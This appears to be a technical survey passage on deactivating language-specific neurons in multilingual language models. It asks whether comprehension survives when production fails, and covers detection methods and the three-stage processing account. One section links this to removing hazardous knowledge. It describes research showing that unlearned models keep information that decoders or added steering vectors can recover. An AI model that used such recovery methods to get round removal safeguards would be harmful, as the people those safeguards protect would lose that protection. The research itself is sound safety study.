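# Comprehension and production after one language is removed from a multilingual language model

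## What does it mean for a model to understand a language that it cannot write?

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that reads and writes text in many languages. A very small share of its internal units, called neurons, matters far more for one language than for the others. Researchers can switch off those neurons while the model runs to try to remove that language, which is called the target language. The model then writes the target language badly or not at all, while its other languages usually suffer much less. It may still be able to read the target language, but few researchers have designed experiments to test this.

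In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) turned off the neurons for Simplified Chinese in LLaMA-2-70B, a large open model from Meta, and asked it in Simplified Chinese to speak as a climber on the summit of Mount Everest. The reply kept to the climber and the summit but mixed Traditional Chinese characters with English. One English sentence correctly restated the opening of the question, so the model had evidently got some meaning out of the Chinese, though a single reply cannot show how much.

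### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Writing a page of Chinese takes hundreds of runs, and from the second run onwards the input includes Chinese the model has already written.

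The model keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, for each token, known as the residual stream. Each layer of the network reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

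Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. The feed-forward block works on one token at a time, and its hidden units are the neurons. Slightly simplified from the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the block's output for a stream vector x is

FFN(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₘwₘ, where nᵢ = g(x · kᵢ).

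Here kᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i, g is a fixed non-linear function, and nᵢ is the neuron's activation. The neuron adds the vector wᵢ, scaled by nᵢ, to the stream. A common reading of the formula, which goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), is that kᵢ responds to some pattern in the text and wᵢ makes the tokens that tend to follow that pattern more likely.

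Deactivating a neuron means setting nᵢ to zero, which removes its term from the sum, so every later layer receives a stream without that contribution. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, set the neuron's weights to zero instead, which has the same effect in a feed-forward block. They also count rows and columns of the attention matrices as neurons, so their figures cover more of the network than those of Tang and colleagues.

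Zeroing a neuron's activation leaves its stored weights, the vectors kᵢ and wᵢ, unchanged, so lifting the intervention fully restores the original model. Because this kind of deactivation can never delete information from the stored weights, "deleted" must describe the running model with the neurons off. Information is deleted if the model no longer holds it in any form that its other parts could use, whereas its expression is blocked if the model still holds it but cannot turn it into output in the target language.

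Ferrando and colleagues also warn that setting a component to zero can push a model away from its normal activations, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect zero to be a component's default value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes removing a component's information from inserting misleading information. Its example is a classifier that depends on one component to choose between two labels. Without that component's information, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of one half. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from an input with the other label, the classifier confidently chooses the wrong label, which the paper calls "spoofing".

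Language-specific neurons, which a detection method links to one or a few languages, seem especially open to spoofing, where an intervention gives the model a misleading signal. Tang and colleagues chose neurons that are active mainly on text in one or two languages, so most of them are probably near zero on English text. Holding them at zero while the model processes Chinese may both remove information and supply the signal that normally accompanies another language. Garbled Chinese is therefore fairly weak evidence that the model has lost anything. An ability that survives the intervention is easier to interpret, since a misleading signal is unlikely to have created it.

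### Comprehension and production

Comprehension here means using the meaning of target-language input. An answer that depends on that meaning is evidence of comprehension, whether the answer is text in any language or a single letter in a multiple-choice test. Production means writing fluent and relevant text in the target language. Both definitions concern only the model's inputs and outputs, so they don't depend on whether the model is aware.

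Translating from the target language and answering questions in English about a target-language passage both require comprehension, but neither requires the model to write in the target language. Translating into the target language and writing freely in it require production, but the model doesn't need to understand a target-language prompt if the source text or instruction is in English.

The tasks in each pair test different things. A translator has to convey the whole sentence, but a question about a passage may depend on one name, and a model can sometimes answer it from general knowledge without using the passage. A model writing freely has to come up with the content that would be provided in translation into the target language, so a poor essay may reflect poor ideas as well as poor Chinese.

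If the instruction for free writing is in the target language, the task requires both comprehension and production, so a bad result could come from a failure of either. Much of the published evidence has this form. Tang and colleagues asked questions in each target language, expected answers in the same language and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 10. They also measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts real text in the target language. This has the same drawback, because good prediction depends on both understanding the preceding words and giving the right next word a high probability. Both measures suited their aim, which was to find out whether the neurons mattered to the language at all. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) comes closer to separating comprehension from production by giving the same altered models multiple-choice tests as well as open-ended questions.

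Researchers call it a dissociation when an intervention harms one ability and spares another. The term is common in the study of brain injury, where damage to Broca's area classically impairs speech more than understanding. Tang and colleagues cite Broca's and Wernicke's areas as inspiration for their search. The comparison suggests what to look for in a language model, but it is not evidence that the model has a similar division.

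### Three hypotheses

In a multilingual model's middle layers, representations of sentences with similar meanings tend to lie close together, whatever the language. This region is called the shared space. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, propose that some neurons (Type-1 transfer neurons) move representations into the shared space and others (Type-2) move them out of it towards a particular language.

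If the deletion hypothesis is right, switching the neurons off would leave the running model without usable knowledge of the target language. The model could no longer get from words to their meanings or from meanings to words, so it should fail all four tasks.

If the intervention mostly affected Type-2 neurons, the result would be blocked expression. Target-language text would still reach the shared space, where the model could work with its meaning, but the model could not express that meaning in the target language. It should then still be able to translate from the language and answer questions in English about a passage written in it, but not translate into the language or write freely in it.

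The remaining possibility is damage on the input side, as one would expect from the loss of Type-1 neurons. The model would keep its knowledge, including how to write the language, but target-language text would no longer reach that knowledge in usable form, so comprehension should fail. Production from an English prompt should start well, because English still reaches the shared space and the output side is intact. It may soon get worse, though, because the model has to process its own target-language output at every step, and the damage impairs that processing too.

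| Task | Input | Output | Deletion | Blocked expression | Input-side damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from the target language | Target language | English | Fails | Survives | Fails |
| English answers about a target-language passage | Target language | English | Fails | Survives | Fails |
| Translation into the target language | English | Target language | Fails | Fails | Short sentences survive, longer text may degrade |
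| Free writing from an English instruction | English | Target language | Fails | Fails | Starts well, may degrade |

Blocked expression makes the most distinctive predictions. Deletion and input-side damage both predict that comprehension will fail. They differ only in whether they predict that the model can still write the language when prompted in English, and short outputs test this better than long ones.

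Real interventions may also produce mixtures. A set of deactivated neurons can include both transfer types, and an intervention can delete some knowledge while leaving the rest. For example, a model that lost only the information needed to spell out words would get the same results on the four tasks as a model whose expression was blocked. A clean dissociation would therefore show that the model still has the knowledge that reading requires, but not that the intervention deleted nothing.

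Scores can also mislead when a model stops giving valid answers, as may have happened in an experiment on a related problem. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to lose its knowledge of high-school chemistry, changing either layer 2 or layer 30. Changing layer 30 had no effect on English chemistry questions, where accuracy stayed at 86%. Changing layer 2 cut that accuracy to 2%, but it also cut accuracy on German history and law questions, which the researchers wanted to preserve, from 58% to 1%. They conclude that changing layer 2 erased the chemistry and wrecked the model's grasp of other languages. But the questions had four options, so blind guessing would score about 25%. Accuracy of 1 or 2% suggests that the model had largely stopped giving valid answers, in which case the scores are weak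 evidence of what it still knew.

### Why the difference matters for claims of removal

Researchers sometimes remove a language from a model to test a method meant for removing dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge about biological weapons. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Data Filtering*, training a small model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 2,048 feed-forward units per layer for Spanish, arranged the training so that text labelled as Spanish changed only those parts, and then set them to zero. They judged success by the model's loss on Spanish text, a measure closely related to perplexity, but acknowledge that loss may not reflect performance on actual tasks. A high loss could mean that the model has lost Spanish altogether, or that it can no longer predict Spanish words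 but could still answer an English question about a Spanish story. The second case would be a serious gap if the material were hazardous, because a user could supply a technical document and ask the model to explain it.

The other evidence for real removal is better. A larger model, with biology removed by the same method, needed retraining on about 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the original performance, as many as a model whose training data had left out biology and neighbouring subjects. After a standard unlearning method, which alters a finished model by further training, 13 million tokens were enough.

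Work on unlearning gives more general grounds for caution. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove that a model's output can conceal information that its hidden vectors still contain. Adding the same amount to every token's score does not change the output of softmax. Suppose that moving the final vector in a certain direction raises all the scores by nearly the same amount, where ε measures how far the increases are from being equal. If μ is the signal about some secret along that direction, the output reveals at most ε² · Var(μ) about the secret, which approaches zero as ε does. Their lower bound on the information in the hidden vector does not depend on ε. The proof makes assumptions about the noise in the vector and shows only that concealment is possible.

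They also found it in practice by training small decoders to read answers directly from the hidden layers of unlearned models, then testing the decoders on questions held out from that training. For a question about the year of a stag party, models treated with three different unlearning methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but decoders attached to a late layer recovered the correct year, 2005, from all three.

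In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) found a similar result across languages. They taught models facts about fictitious authors, then trained the models to respond that they did not know them. Adding one vector to the hidden states while the model ran restored 50% of the unlearned knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model. They argue that unlearning gives a stronger guarantee if it changes the shared space, because it then reduces access to the knowledge itself and not only its expression in one language. These experiments are only analogous to deactivation, because they removed facts by further training, whereas deactivation removes a language by zeroing neurons.

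How much this matters depends on what a developer claims. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reserves "true forgetting" for a model that behaves like one trained from scratch without the data, and ranks suppression of outputs lowest. Another survey, *SoK* (2025), treats suppression as the more practical aim because full removal is so hard to guarantee. Suppression is enough for a company that only wants its chatbot to stop replying in Spanish, but a developer who says that a model has lost a dangerous ability needs deletion or something close to it.

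Claims that a model has recovered an ability also need a standard. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies small networks that report which features are present in an input. It counts a suppressed feature as recovered only if the feature's output rises again and distinguishes inputs that contain the feature from inputs that do not. By the same standard, a model that produces Chinese characters again after some adjustment has recovered Chinese only if the text also fits the question.

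## Which neurons are switched off, and does the choice favour reading or writing?

Whether a model can still read the target language depends partly on which neurons researchers switch off. They select neurons using detection methods that score every neuron for its link to each language. Later work follows two methods from 2024, neither of which distinguishes neurons that help the model read a language from neurons that help it write.

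### Language activation probability entropy

To find their language-specific neurons, Tang and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model and recorded how often each neuron's activation rose above zero. For a given neuron, let pₖ be the share of tokens in language k on which it is active. Dividing each pₖ by the sum over all languages gives values p′ₖ that add up to one, and the neuron's score is the entropy of these values:

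LAPE = −(p′₁ ln p′₁ + p′₂ ln p′₂ + … + p′ₗ ln p′ₗ), where l is the number of languages.

LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a quantity is spread, so a low score means a neuron's activity is concentrated in a few languages.

In an invented model with three languages, a neuron is active on 60% of Chinese tokens, 3% of English tokens and 3% of French tokens. Normalising these probabilities by their sum, 0.66, gives about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so the entropy is about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A neuron that is equally active in all three languages has the highest possible entropy, ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

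Normalisation discards the overall level of activity. A neuron with probabilities of 0.006, 0.0003 and 0.0003 also scores 0.37, although it is hardly ever active. Tang and colleagues therefore required a neuron's activation probability to exceed a threshold in at least one language. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 in LLaMA-2-70B. They then selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, about 23,000 of that model's 2.29 million.

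*Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the threshold also determines which languages a selected neuron belongs to. The neuron belongs to every language in which its activation probability exceeds the threshold, not only the language in which it is most active. If a selected neuron were active on 60% of Chinese tokens and 55% of Japanese tokens, it would belong to both sets, and switching off the Chinese set would remove part of the Japanese one.

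Tang and colleagues also tried other ways of selecting neurons. When they used the average size of a neuron's activation instead of its frequency, the resulting sets were less specific to one language. Removing the Indonesian set, for example, also damaged the model's Spanish. Removing the sets chosen by LAPE mostly damaged the intended language.

### Measuring the effect of removing a neuron

Zhao and colleagues score a neuron by how far the output of its layer moves when they remove it. They call the method Parallel Language-specific Neuron Detection, or PLND. If h is the residual stream entering a layer T, and T₋ₙ is the same layer without neuron N, the importance of N for a document c is

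Imp(N | c) = ‖T₋ₙ(h) − T(h)‖,

which is the length of the difference between the two outputs. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its importance reaches a fixed threshold on every document in a collection of web texts in that language. The Chinese collection had 20,000 documents.

Removing neurons one at a time would take too long, so Zhao and colleagues score them in parallel. In a feed-forward block, removing neuron i changes the output only by nᵢwᵢ, the neuron's activation times its output weight vector. Its importance on a single token is therefore |nᵢ| · ‖wᵢ‖, and one run of the model gives this value for every neuron. PLND thus accounts for the strength of the activation and the size of the output weight vector, whereas LAPE records only whether the activation is positive.

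PLND also covers attention. For the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which, Zhao and colleagues estimate how much the attention weights would change without a given row or column. Including attention may matter for comprehension, because a model uses it to combine information from several words. Switching off a LAPE set does not directly alter the attention weights.

The PLND definition does not compare languages, so a neuron that is important for all text would count as specific to every language. Zhao and colleagues checked whether such general-purpose neurons explained their results. Only 0.02% of all neurons were selected for every language they studied. In one test on mathematics problems, switching off a large part of the language-specific neurons in Mistral cut average accuracy outside English from 26.3% to 18.3%. Leaving the shared neurons on raised it only to 18.7%.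 English accuracy stayed at about 46% throughout, which is good evidence that the damage did not come from neurons needed for reasoning in general.

### Why neither score separates reading from writing

LAPE measures how a neuron's activity correlates with the input text, but a neuron can be active on most Chinese tokens and still have little effect on the model. PLND measures a neuron's effect on the output of a single layer, and later layers may cancel that effect or not use it.

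Both methods use ordinary running text, which makes it hard to tell reading from writing. At each token of a Chinese article, the model takes in Chinese and predicts Chinese. A neuron that helps it recognise the characters and a neuron that raises the probability of a Chinese continuation will tend to be active on the same tokens. Both can have low entropy and change their layer's output. To separate them, researchers would need either text in which the input and output languages differ, such as translation prompts, or a score for the direction in which a neuron moves the representation. Tezuka and Inoue use such a score to distinguish their two types of transfer neurons.

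The experiments that showed these neurons to be important also give little evidence about whether they favour reading or writing. Zhao and colleagues tested PLND on summaries of news articles in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Switching off the selected neurons, about 0.13% of the total, reduced Vicuna's average score from 26.6 to 0.37, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 26.7. Summarising an article in its own language takes both comprehension and production, so the drop could come from damage to either.

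Some evidence suggests that the neurons LAPE selects depend more on script than on word order. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) applied LAPE to altered versions of the same sentences. When they rewrote Hindi in Latin letters, LAPE selected an almost entirely different set of neurons. Across the languages with non-Latin scripts, the neurons common to the original and the rewritten text typically made up less than 30% of all the neurons selected for either. Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect, with overlap often above 70% for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai.

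Many "Chinese neurons" may therefore be neurons for Chinese characters. That would fit the reply about Mount Everest, in which the model replaced Simplified characters with Traditional ones and English. But a model must recognise characters to read and choose them to write, so a link to script does not show whether a neuron supports reading or writing. Experimenters could also test the model on Chinese in Latin letters, which it might still understand even if it fails on characters. If they tested only the usual script, they could mistake the loss of a writing system for the loss of a language.

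A neuron linked to a language also isn't necessarily useful for learning it. Zhao and colleagues improved their models more by training PLND neurons than by training random ones. *Language Unalignability* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for LAPE, from a case study of translation between Chinese and Yami, an Austronesian language. In the cleanest comparison, training the selected neurons raised scores by 0.29 points more than training a random subset of equal size (interval −0.82 to 1.24) on BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to a reference translation. The study's other conditions were weak tests because many models scored zero whichever neurons the researchers trained. Training neurons is also a different intervention from switching them off.

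### Where the neurons lie

The 2024 studies found most language-specific neurons at the two ends of the network. In LLaMA-2-70B, which has 80 layers, Tang and colleagues counted about 7,000 in the second layer, roughly 100 in each layer from the 5th to the 47th, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four. They proposed that the early neurons bring different languages into a shared space and that the late ones turn the result into the vocabulary of a particular language.

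Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, found a similar pattern using a third method. They averaged each neuron's output over a text and measured how well that average distinguished the target language from five others. They then selected the 1,000 neurons whose high values best indicated the target language and the 1,000 whose low values did. Most of these were in the first and last few layers. They counted about 1.36 million neurons in LLaMA-2-7B, compared with 352,000 for Tang and colleagues, so they evidently included units outside the hidden layer of the feed-forward block.

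Even the 2024 evidence was not uniform. Using PLND, Zhao and colleagues found fewer language-specific attention neurons in the middle layers, but a fairly constant number of feed-forward ones across layers. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, did not fit the two-ended pattern. According to Tang and colleagues' layer counts, only 14 of its 653 Chinese neurons were in the first 20 of its 30 layers, and 547 were in the last five. In LLaMA-2-70B, by contrast, the first two layers held about 21% of the Chinese neurons and the last four about 29%.

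Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, then applied LAPE to newer models and 21 languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, the language-specific neurons were concentrated in layers 17 to 28. Their number peaked at layers 27 and 28, with only modest peaks around layers 3 to 4 and 8 to 9. The other models, Mistral-Nemo and two sizes of Aya Expanse, also had most of these neurons in later layers. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or training data explain the contrast with the older models, but they did not test either explanation.

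Later studies do not all find the same pattern. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) still reports peaks in both the initial and the late layers. A "language-specific" set therefore may not cover both ends of the network, so interpreting a comprehension test requires the layer counts for the particular model and method.

### Why a late set should harm writing more

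Suppose researchers switch off neurons only in layers 17 to 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, then give the model a passage in the target language and ask a question about it in English. Layers 0 to 16 compute what they would in the unaltered model. If they have moved the passage into the shared space, its meaning is still in the residual stream. The later layers can use it to produce an English answer, and most of the neurons they need for English are still on.

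To write in the target language, the model has to turn a meaning into that language's tokens, and much of this happens in the late layers. When Gurgurov and colleagues converted the residual stream at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B directly into tokens, target-language tokens appeared mainly in layers 25 to 30. Errors also build up over a long text, whereas a single-letter answer requires only one correct token.

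Switching off a set of neurons drawn mainly from late layers should therefore produce something like blocked expression. But this prediction is based on the neurons' position, and it assumes that the model has done most of its reading by layer 17. Attention in later layers still moves information between the tokens of the passage, and difficult questions may require some of that. The number of neurons in a layer also does not show how much they matter, so the few that LAPE selects in early layers could be enough to impair reading.

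Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that early neurons affect reading. In Vicuna, switching off the Chinese neurons in the first eight layers cut accuracy on Chinese reading comprehension from about 55% to 45%, without reducing English accuracy. Switching off those in the first six had almost no effect. They used the same test to choose how many layers to call "understanding" layers. They settled on eight for Vicuna and six for Mistral because switching off neurons in that many layers harmed Chinese the most while largely sparing English. The size of the effect in Chinese therefore partly reflects this choice, and results in other languages are a fairer test.

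Another reason detection methods might miss neurons that matter for reading is that LAPE favours neurons active in only one or two languages, so it tends to pass over those that help the model read many. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, adapted LAPE to features, which are directions in a model's activations rather than single neurons. In Llama 3.2 1B, features specific to one language were mostly in the middle to late layers, while features shared by 9 to 15 of the 15 languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers.

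If neurons follow the same pattern, many of those used for reading Chinese also serve other languages, and a search for Chinese-specific neurons will miss them. Comprehension could then survive because the researchers never switched off the neurons it depends on. Such a result would still show that the model can read Chinese without the neurons they did switch off, but not that an intervention aimed at reading would fail. It would also be a poor guide to how thoroughly other methods could remove the language.

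### Related languages and English

Shared neurons also make it difficult to remove one language without damaging others. Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the Chinese and Japanese neurons in LLaMA-2 overlapped, probably because the two languages share characters, and that switching off either set damaged both languages. Removing growing numbers of French neurons damaged Spanish more than the other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found that Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, more than two thirds of each language's set. Kojima and colleagues reported overlaps below 5% for every pair of their six languages, so the amount of sharing depends on the selection method as well as on the languages.

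LAPE identifies unusually few English-specific neurons. Tang and colleagues found 836 in LLaMA-2-70B, compared with 5,153 for Chinese and 6,082 for French. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found 61 for English, 681 for Chinese and 1,492 for Tibetan. Tang and colleagues suggest that the dominant language in the training data requires fewer dedicated neurons. Alternatively, the neurons used for English may also be active when the model processes other languages, which would give them high entropy.

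*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the low English count also comes partly from how LAPE defines activity. LLaMA models compute a neuron's activation as the product of two terms, and LAPE checks only whether the first, called the gate, is positive. The gate can fall to about −0.28, so a neuron that LAPE counts as inactive may still write to the residual stream. If a neuron had one range of negative gate values for English and another for every other language, LAPE would miss the difference.

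The 2026 method compares the full distributions of gate values. For two languages a and b, it computes the overlap

S(a, b) = ∫ min(pₐ(v), p_b(v)) dv,

where pₐ(v) is the density of gate value v on text in language a. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they never coincide. The method then splits the languages into two groups with as little overlap between them as possible, and links the neuron to the smaller group.

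In Llama-3.1-8B, intervening on the English neurons that LAPE selected caused no measurable damage, while intervening on the new English set raised the prediction loss on English Wikipedia by 1.47. On average over seven languages, intervening on the new sets did 4.9 times as much damage to the target language per neuron as intervening on the LAPE sets. The intervention replaced each activation with the neuron's average over the other languages, not with zero as in ordinary deactivation, so it gave the model a signal typical of those languages. The researchers report that using averages instead of zeros did not put LAPE at a disadvantage.

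The result for Chinese matters more for tests of comprehension. Intervening on neurons specific to Chinese had little effect under any of the three methods compared. The largest increase in loss on Chinese Wikipedia was 0.33, for LAPE. About 93% of the Chinese neurons that the new method found were shared with other languages, most often with Japanese alone. Intervening on the 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese.

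Switching off only this model's Chinese-specific neurons may therefore hardly affect its Chinese. If the model still understands Chinese afterwards, we learn little unless it also clearly fails to produce Chinese under the same intervention. Switching off the shared neurons would be a stronger test, but it would also damage the model's Japanese.

### Removing a direction from the residual stream

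Some researchers doubt that single neurons are the right units to remove. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) point to superposition, in which one neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. Switching off such a neuron to remove Chinese may also remove something unrelated to Chinese.

They used sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a vector x from the residual stream as a combination of directions from a large dictionary:

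x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction, or feature, and fᵢ is that feature's activation. On any given token, most features have zero activation. For each language, Deng and colleagues scored every feature by its mean activation on text in that language minus its mean activation on text in the others. For most languages, a single feature scored far above the rest.

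They removed a feature by directional ablation, which subtracts from x the part that lies along the feature's direction:

x′ = x − d̂(d̂ · x),

where d̂ is the direction scaled to length one. If x is (3, 4) and d̂ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The stream keeps everything at right angles to the direction and loses everything along it.

Directional ablation differs from deactivating a neuron in ways that affect what a test can show. Deactivation removes one neuron's contribution, and other neurons may still add similar information. Directional ablation removes everything that earlier layers have added along the direction, whichever neurons or attention heads added it. Later layers can add it again unless the researchers repeat the ablation there. Ablation also removes any unrelated information along the same direction, and it sets that component of the residual stream to zero, which may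 not be its normal value on any text.

Deng and colleagues ablated the top two features for each language, one layer at a time, in two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. The prediction loss rose much more for the target language than for others. In some layers, removing two French features together raised the loss on French by more than the sum of their separate effects, while for Spanish and Japanese the effects added up. This suggests that one French feature can partly compensate when the other is removed, so a test that removes only one may underestimate how much the model relies on them. Some overlap between languages remained, since in six layers of the smaller Gemma model the second French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

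In another experiment, they placed French and Korean nouns at the end of Spanish sentences. The Spanish feature was more active on these nouns than when the nouns stood alone, and the feature for the noun's own language was less active. Both changes were larger in deeper layers. The features therefore respond to the language of the surrounding text as well as to the word itself. A model needs that information to continue in the right language, so the deeper features could well serve writing, although the same information might also help it interpret an ambiguous word.

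In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) found such features without comparing languages. They kept the features that were active on all 100 sample sentences in the target language, then discarded those that were also active on every sequence of random tokens. This usually left fewer than five features per language at the layer they examined in Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating the top two at each layer in turn raised the loss substantially only for the target language. English was again an exception. Ablating its features caused almost no change in loss at most layers, possibly because information about English is spread over many features that also represent general concepts.

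Ablation generally increased prediction loss more in later layers. That would fit a role in writing, but prediction loss, like perplexity, does not separate comprehension from production. The model also has fewer layers left to restore a missing direction before it outputs a token, so a later ablation could increase loss more even if the feature were no more important than an earlier one.

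## Why might reading and writing depend on different parts of the model?

An intervention can affect reading and writing separately only if they depend on partly different components. The main reason to expect that they do is a three-stage account of multilingual processing, in which early layers map text into a space shared across languages, middle layers process its meaning, and late layers turn the result into words of one language.

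### The three-stage account

The account comes from Zhao and colleagues, who gave two models questions in languages other than English. They converted the hidden vectors at each layer into vocabulary tokens and counted how many were English. Most tokens were non-English in the first layers, English in the middle layers, and non-English again in the last layers.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that the models use English to interpret a question and solve the task, then translate the answer into the language of the question. They attributed the reasoning in the solving stage to the attention blocks and the recall of facts to the feed-forward blocks.

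### English or a neutral space

Researchers disagree about whether the middle layers work in English. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites Wendler and colleagues (2024) and Schut and colleagues (2025) as evidence that models such as LLaMA-2 reason in an English-based space whatever language they read and write. Wong and colleagues more cautiously describe what Wendler and colleagues found as a space of concepts aligned with English. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, list the same work among the arguments for a space organised around concepts.

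The method's results fit both readings, because converting a vector into tokens always gives tokens of some language, even if the vector represents a concept that belongs to none. English may rank highest only because it dominated the training data and its words lie closest to the vector. Zhao and colleagues also found that Chinese Llama, a bilingual model for English and Chinese, reasoned mainly in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reports that when a model received English audio clips and English prompts, 52.6% of the top-ranked tokens in its middle layers were English and 38.5% were Chinese.

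Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, avoided the problem by comparing neuron activations directly. They gave BLOOM the same Bible verses in several languages. A verse and its translation produced more similar activations than two unrelated verses in different languages, even for Chinese and Arabic, whose scripts have no tokens in common with the other languages. In the middle layers, meaning affected the activations more than it did at either end of the network, and language affected them less. They call the shared space a "Lingua Franca" and do not identify it with English.

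The best evidence that a shared space does not need English comes from Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained small models on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and one model on French, German, Arabic and Chinese alone. They broke down the feed-forward computation into sparse features and measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread over the languages, using the same entropy formula as LAPE. In the 12-layer models, features were most multilingual in the middle layers. The model without English showed the same pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6, but models with only four layers did not. As the share of English increased, the overlap between the other languages' features and the English ones grew from 77% to 84%.

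A space that does not depend on English may still not be neutral. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained on English and a second language with models trained on English alone. Adding the second language changed the relative positions of English concepts. The change was larger than the difference between two English-only training runs, and on average it was largest in the middle layers.

Martins and Dunn found that information about the input language also remains in the middle layers. They ran 400,000 parallel sentences from the European Parliament through Llama 3.2 1B in Portuguese, Spanish and French. In the first, eighth and last of its 16 layers, at least 98% of the Portuguese and Spanish sentences had vectors closest to the average for their own language. They also trained a classifier to recognise about 200 languages from the vectors at each layer. Its F1 score, an accuracy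 measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88.

These results are compatible with a shared space, because a vector with thousands of dimensions can represent meaning along some directions and language along others. A Spanish sentence can be closer to the Spanish average than to the French average and still be more similar to its French translation than to an unrelated French sentence. Wong and colleagues cite Dumas and colleagues (2025), who separated the two kinds of information by patching, which means copying vectors between runs of a model.

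The effect of removing a language depends less on whether the shared space is English than on how early the meaning of a text becomes available in a form the model can use for other languages. But if the space is close to English, answers in English should be especially robust, because they need little conversion at the end.

### How transfer neurons move a representation

Zhao and colleagues' account does not explain what moves a representation from one stage to the next. Tezuka and Inoue propose that individual feed-forward neurons cause much of this movement. Each neuron pushes the residual stream in a fixed direction, and some of these directions might move a representation into or out of the shared space.

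To test the idea, they needed a location for each space. They ran 1,000 sentences per language through a model, took the residual stream at the last token of each sentence and averaged the results. For language L at a given layer, this average, or centroid, is

C_L = (1/n) Σₖ h_L,ₖ,

where h_L,ₖ is the vector for sentence k and n is the number of sentences. For the shared space, they used pairs of translated sentences and averaged the English vector with the vector for the other language:

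C_shared = (1/n) Σₖ ½(h_en,ₖ + h_L,ₖ) = ½(C_en + C_L).

The second equality holds because the order of averaging makes no difference. The shared centroid is therefore the midpoint between the English centroid and the other language's centroid. Tezuka and Inoue chose it because they assume that the shared space is centred on English, so their method cannot settle the dispute over whether it is.

They then scored each neuron by how much closer it brings the representation to a centroid C:

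Scoreᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ [cos(sₖ + nᵢ,ₖwᵢ, C) − cos(sₖ, C)].

Here sₖ is the residual stream just before the feed-forward block, nᵢ,ₖ is the neuron's activation on sentence k, wᵢ is its output weight vector, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A positive score means the neuron, on its own, usually moves the representation towards C. In an invented two-dimensional example, the stream is (3, 1) and the centroid is (0, 1), so their similarity is 0.32. A neuron that adds (0, 1) changes the stream to (3, 2) and raises the similarity to 0.55, so it contributes 0.24 to the score for that sentence.

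For Type-1 neurons, C is the shared centroid, and Tezuka and Inoue searched layers 1 to 20. For Type-2 neurons, C is the target language's centroid, and they searched layers 21 to 32. They used LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B and Aya Expanse 8B, which all have 32 layers. They chose the boundary between the two ranges by comparing translated sentence pairs with unrelated ones at each layer. They measured every neuron against its own layer's centroid because the English centroid moves along a curved path through the network. For each language, they kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of each type, or about 0.2% of the total.

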